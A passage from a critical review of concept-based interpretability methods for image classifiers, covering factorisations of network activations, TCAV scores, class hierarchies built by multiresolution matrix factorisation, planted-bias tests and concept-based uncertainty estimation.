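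Three of the 20 group-sparsity factors meet the strict criterion used earlier, that all the listed classes belong to one superclass, but only one of the total-variation factors does. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, eight factors met it. Some drop is expected, since this network was never trained to distinguish classes such as willows and wardrobes. The fits also used different penalties, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to training.

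A few of the strange combinations appear under both penalties: wardrobes with streetcars and buses, lions with girls, and dolphins with cockroaches. Wardrobes and buses are large boxes that fill the frame, and a lion's mane surrounds its face much as long hair does. These factors may describe real similarities in shape that CIFAR-100's labels don't capture. Their recurrence isn't enough to confirm this, because both fits used the same kind of activations and pixels and would share any bias in them.

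The TCAV scores add less support than they seem to. Each penalty gives 200 combinations of factor and class, and every factor must have some highest-scoring classes. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so three classes picked at random are all animals one time in six. The match between the cattle, elephant and camel factor and three animal classes is therefore weak evidence by itself. Three random classes are all vehicles only one time in 30, so the result for trains, bridges and castles is more surprising, although bridges and castles are not vehicles. Saini and Papalexakis report that the total-variation factor for sea, mountain, cloud and rocket behaves similarly, but only the rocket is a vehicle, and the sky seems a more likely link.

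They report no test with random concepts and no significance test. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten of 200 meaningless combinations would appear significant, so a test would also have to correct for the number of comparisons. They describe ship, airplane and bird as having a high influence on the output for the dolphin factor's images, but the TCAV score for ship measures how the ship score of ship photographs changes when their activations move towards those of the dolphins.

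### Is it the blue background?

Saini and Papalexakis suggest that the background explains the group of dolphins, whales and plains. Dolphins and whales often appear against blue sea and plains beneath blue sky, and ships, airplanes and birds also often appear against blue. This explanation is probably right, since dolphins and plains have little else in common. It is less clear whether the grouping reflects something the network learned or just the colours in the photographs.

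The coupled objective includes the pixels, so the fit can reduce its error by giving blue photographs their own factor, even if the network ignores colour. When Saini and Papalexakis fitted the activations alone in their 2020 preprint, they still found a factor whose top classes were whale, rocket, dolphin and sea. The blue group is therefore present in the activations, although an untrained network might produce it too.

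A count supports the earlier suspicion that the pixels make the other factors worse. If we sort the CIFAR-100 classes loosely into people, other animals, plants, vehicles, household objects, and outdoor scenes and buildings, six of the 20 factors found with pixels and group sparsity stay within one category. Without pixels, ten of the 13 printed factors do, including one for pickup trucks, motorcycles, buses and tanks. Even if all seven unprinted factors mixed categories, that would be ten out of 20. This compares only two fits, and other loose categories would change the counts, but an analyst studying the network has good reason to leave the pixels out of the factorisation and use them only for display.

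TCAV could help separate colour from content if the analyst changed the comparison pictures. When TCAV compares the dolphin factor's images with random pictures, the easiest difference to find is that one set is blue. Kim and colleagues describe a relative version that compares two related concepts, such as brown and black hair. The analyst could use it to compare the dolphins and whales with empty seas and skies of the same colour. If the ship score then fell to about 0.5 on average, the original result would have been due to colour.

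A more direct test would be to recolour the water and sky in ship photographs and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. A large fall would mean that the network relies on blue to recognise ships, which may do no harm while every ship is at sea but would make it less reliable for ships in dry dock.

### Finding classes that the network confuses

When labelled images are available, the obvious way to find confused classes is to count the errors for each pair. Factors might help when there are no labels, but the network's own predictions are a strong alternative even then. For the pickup trucks, an analyst could average the network's ten class probabilities over the factor's top images. If nearly all the probability went to "automobile" and "truck", that would show the connection more simply than TCAV does. Saini and Papalexakis do not report these averages, so it is hard to tell what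 the TCAV scores added.

A factorisation offers more when the question is how many classes relate to one another at once. Ithapu, in *Decoding the Deep*, arranges classes in a hierarchy with a method called multiresolution matrix factorisation. It starts from a table $C$ of similarities between classes and approximates it as

$$
C\approx Q_1^{\top}Q_2^{\top}\cdots Q_L^{\top}\,\Lambda\,Q_L\cdots Q_2Q_1,
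$$

where each $Q_\ell$ is a rotation that mixes only a few classes, and $\Lambda$ is diagonal except for a small block. Take three classes, pita, chapati and ketchup, with invented similarities:

$$
C=\begin{pmatrix}5&4&1\\4&5&1\\1&1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad
Q_1CQ_1^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}9&0&1.41\\0&1&0\\1.41&0&5\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The rotation replaces pita and chapati with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The difference has no remaining connection to anything else, so the method sets it aside. The sum, which we could call "bread", stays and can combine with ketchup at the next level. Classes that combine early are closely related, and those that combine last are the most distinct.

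Ithapu applied this to 12 food classes in VGG-S, an ImageNet network, using its last hidden layer and rotations of five classes at a time. The first level combined four breads (pita, limpa, chapati and bannock) with chutney. Salad, salsa and sauté joined at the second level, margarine and shortcake at the third, then strawberry, and finally ketchup. Ithapu interprets this order as a meal, with breads first, then side dishes, then dressing and dessert. Chutney probably joined early because it appears beside chapatis in photographs.

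Ithapu asks whether this interpretation reads too much into the hierarchies. He repeated the analysis with rotations of three and four classes and got similar results. The eight classes from the first two levels were already the strongest group in the third convolutional layer. He also factorised the pixels alone, a control that the coupled method's CIFAR-100 study lacks, and this grouped classes with correlated colours first. However, he did not compare the results with those from an untrained network, and an early convolutional layer might group breads by their pale, rough texture without representing anything about meals.

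The table of similarities also leaves out variation within a class, which limits what the method can find. Each entry averages the products of activations over all pairs of images from two classes, which equals the product of the two classes' average activations. If the network mistook only hairless cats for dogs, these averages would barely change. The method also needs class labels to compute them.

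In *The Incremental Multiresolution Matrix Factorization Algorithm* (2017), Ithapu, Kondor and colleagues make the calculation practical by factorising a small block of the table and then inserting the remaining classes one at a time. This was at least 20 times faster than factorising the whole table at once, with about the same error. They suggest that if the hierarchy stops changing from one layer to the next, the later layers may be unnecessary, but they do not test this by removing layers and measuring accuracy.

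A network can also misclassify a photograph that somebody has altered slightly to mislead it. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) factorised the activations of five ImageNet networks before and after such changes, using the position-by-position arrangement. With altered photographs of fire engines, the factor for the windscreen highlighted different areas, and another factor fell from first to third in importance. Stronger changes introduced factors that nobody could interpret, while weaker ones sometimes left all the factors recognisable but changed their weights. The activations differed more from the originals in deeper layers. Factors fitted only to ordinary photographs may therefore not be enough to describe an unusual error.

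One could test the method with a planted fault by training two networks on CIFAR-10, one with correct labels and one with the labels "deer" and "horse" assigned at random to all deer and horses. An analyst who did not know which pair of classes was affected would examine the factors of both networks and try to name the pair. There are 45 pairs, so a guess would rarely be right. The analyst should also try using only the networks' probabilities, because the factors are useful only if they reveal something the probabilities don't.

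None of the papers on the coupled method includes this test. The digit networks trained without some classes had a known fault, but Saini and Papalexakis compared reconstruction errors and did not ask anyone to identify the missing digits. The later networks with half-random labels had errors spread over every class, so there was no particular pair of classes to find.

### Finding reliance on the background

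Several of these studies contain hints that networks rely on the background of an image. Ithapu also built a hierarchy from a mixture of sports equipment and household objects, in which couches were closer to the main sports group than sails or roller coasters were. He suggests that this is because couches and most of that group appear indoors, while sails and roller coasters appear against sky and water. This explanation has the same weakness as the one about the blue backdrop, because he thought of it after seeing the result.

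Tests with planted faults have already provided better evidence here. Kim and colleagues built a dataset for which they knew approximately how much a network should depend on a concept. TCAV's scores closely followed this dependence, while people could not work it out from heat maps. In the CRAFT study, participants had to discover a bias planted in a classifier of huskies and wolves.

The clearest test of a factorisation comes from Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. Their method looks for concepts that one network has and another lacks. They extract ten concepts per class from the first network with CRAFT, which gives a matrix $U_1$ of concept weights for a set of image patches. They then try to predict those weights from the second network's activations $A_2$ by minimising

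$$
\frac1n\|A_2W-U_1\|^2+\lambda\|W\|_1 ,
$$

where $n$ is the number of patches and the second term favours predictions that use few neurons. If the predicted and true weights of a concept correlate strongly, the second network contains the same information. If the correlation is near zero, it probably lacks the concept.

For the planted test, they trained two ResNet-18s to recognise birds and added a small pink square at random positions in some of the photographs. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a sea duck, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it could not help tell them apart. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on the test images, so accuracy did not reveal the difference.

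One of the first network's eider concepts clearly responded to the square, and the second network's activations could not predict that concept (the correlation was about zero). They could still predict two other eider concepts well, one for the black and white plumage and one for water. The method therefore distinguished the planted difference from concepts that the networks shared.

The test was easier than a real investigation would be, because Kondapaneni and colleagues knew which class to examine, the square was conspicuous, and they had a second network trained to ignore it. Someone searching hundreds of classes would find many concepts with low correlations, and the experiment did not measure how many of these would be false alarms.

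On ordinary ImageNet networks, most concepts in one network could be predicted fairly well from another, often with a correlation above 0.6. One exception was a ResNet-50 concept for hands lifting barbells. A small vision transformer's predictions of it were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with people. Replacing a concept's true weights with the predicted ones and running the rest of the ResNet shows whether such a difference affects the output. Poor predictions generally had little effect on the output unless the concept was important.

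The pink square would be difficult for the coupled method because its position in the frame varies, like that of the petal in the earlier example. The method is much better suited to a blue sky, which is always in roughly the same place.

A suitable planted test would therefore use whole backgrounds. One network would train on ships against only blue backgrounds, and the other on ships against backgrounds of every colour. If the method works, the first network should have a blue factor whose TCAV score for "ship" is well above the scores of random concepts. The second network may also have a blue factor, because some of its photographs still contain blue, but that factor's score for "ship" should be close to those of the random concepts. Deleting the blue factor should reduce accuracy on ships far more in the first network than in the second.

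### Judging fitness for new data

Saini and Papalexakis offer the CIFAR-100 study partly as a way to judge whether a network suits a new domain. The idea is attractive because it requires no labels, but it is unclear what result would count as a failure. Grouping dolphins with whales and plains could mean that the network depends on backgrounds, or that its features for sea and sky would be useful in a new task. Saini and Papalexakis do not measure how well the network performs on CIFAR-100, for instance after retraining its last layer, so we cannot check whether coherent factors predict good performance.

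In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) study a network's uncertainty about its predictions. They run each image through the network many times with some neurons switched off at random, and measure how uncertain the predictions are. They then split the images into those with certain predictions and those with uncertain ones, and apply NMF to patches from each group separately. They use Sobol indices to estimate how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty.

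In one example, a ResNet-50 trained on dog breeds labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. The factors behind the label showed a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind its uncertainty showed a wolf's head, fur and legs. These factors are more useful than a low confidence score because they suggest that wolves are missing from the training classes.

They tested whether these factors help to decide which images the network should refuse to classify. Each of 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40% of them from classes unknown to the network. The best rule combined the uncertainty with whether an image's strongest factor came from the certain or the uncertain group. Accuracy on the remaining images was statistically significantly higher with this rule than with uncertainty alone. When the network refused more than about 20% of the images, the rule also removed more of the images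 from unknown classes. A rule based only on the factors did better than uncertainty at medium rates of refusal and worse at high ones.

A second experiment tested whether factor weights can help select new training data. Roberts and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of ten dog breeds, damaged 10% of them with blur or noise, and added 150 images of unfamiliar classes. Both kinds of image can make a network uncertain, but only the unfamiliar classes are worth adding to its training data. The task was to discard the damaged images and keep the informative ones. Averaged over six kinds of damage, filtering by factor weights scored 88.4 out of 100, compared with 79.9 for the best measure of uncertainty. For wavy distortions, the scores were much closer, at 88.3 and 87.8.

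The comparison with the uncertainty scores favoured the factors, however, because only the factors were paired with a classifier trained to recognise the damage. The researchers trained this classifier on the factor weights of image patches to imitate a person choosing the factors that look like noise. Training the same classifier on the raw activations would show whether the factors themselves were responsible for the improvement.

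Ithapu and colleagues also propose using factorisation on new data, by adding a new, unlabelled image to the class hierarchy and seeing whether the hierarchy changes. A large change would suggest that the image contains something the existing classes cannot describe. They report no experiment on this.

The coupled method could be tested on networks whose limits are known in advance. One ResNet-18 would train on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, another only on the four vehicle classes, and a third on shuffled labels. The analyst would factorise each network's activations for CIFAR-100, without the pixels, and have someone rate the factors without knowing which network produced them. The analyst would then train a simple classifier on each network's activations to measure how well they distinguish the CIFAR-100 classes. If the factors are a good guide to what a network has learned, the vehicle network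 should have coherent factors for buses and tractors and muddled ones for mammals, and its classifier should do worst on mammals.
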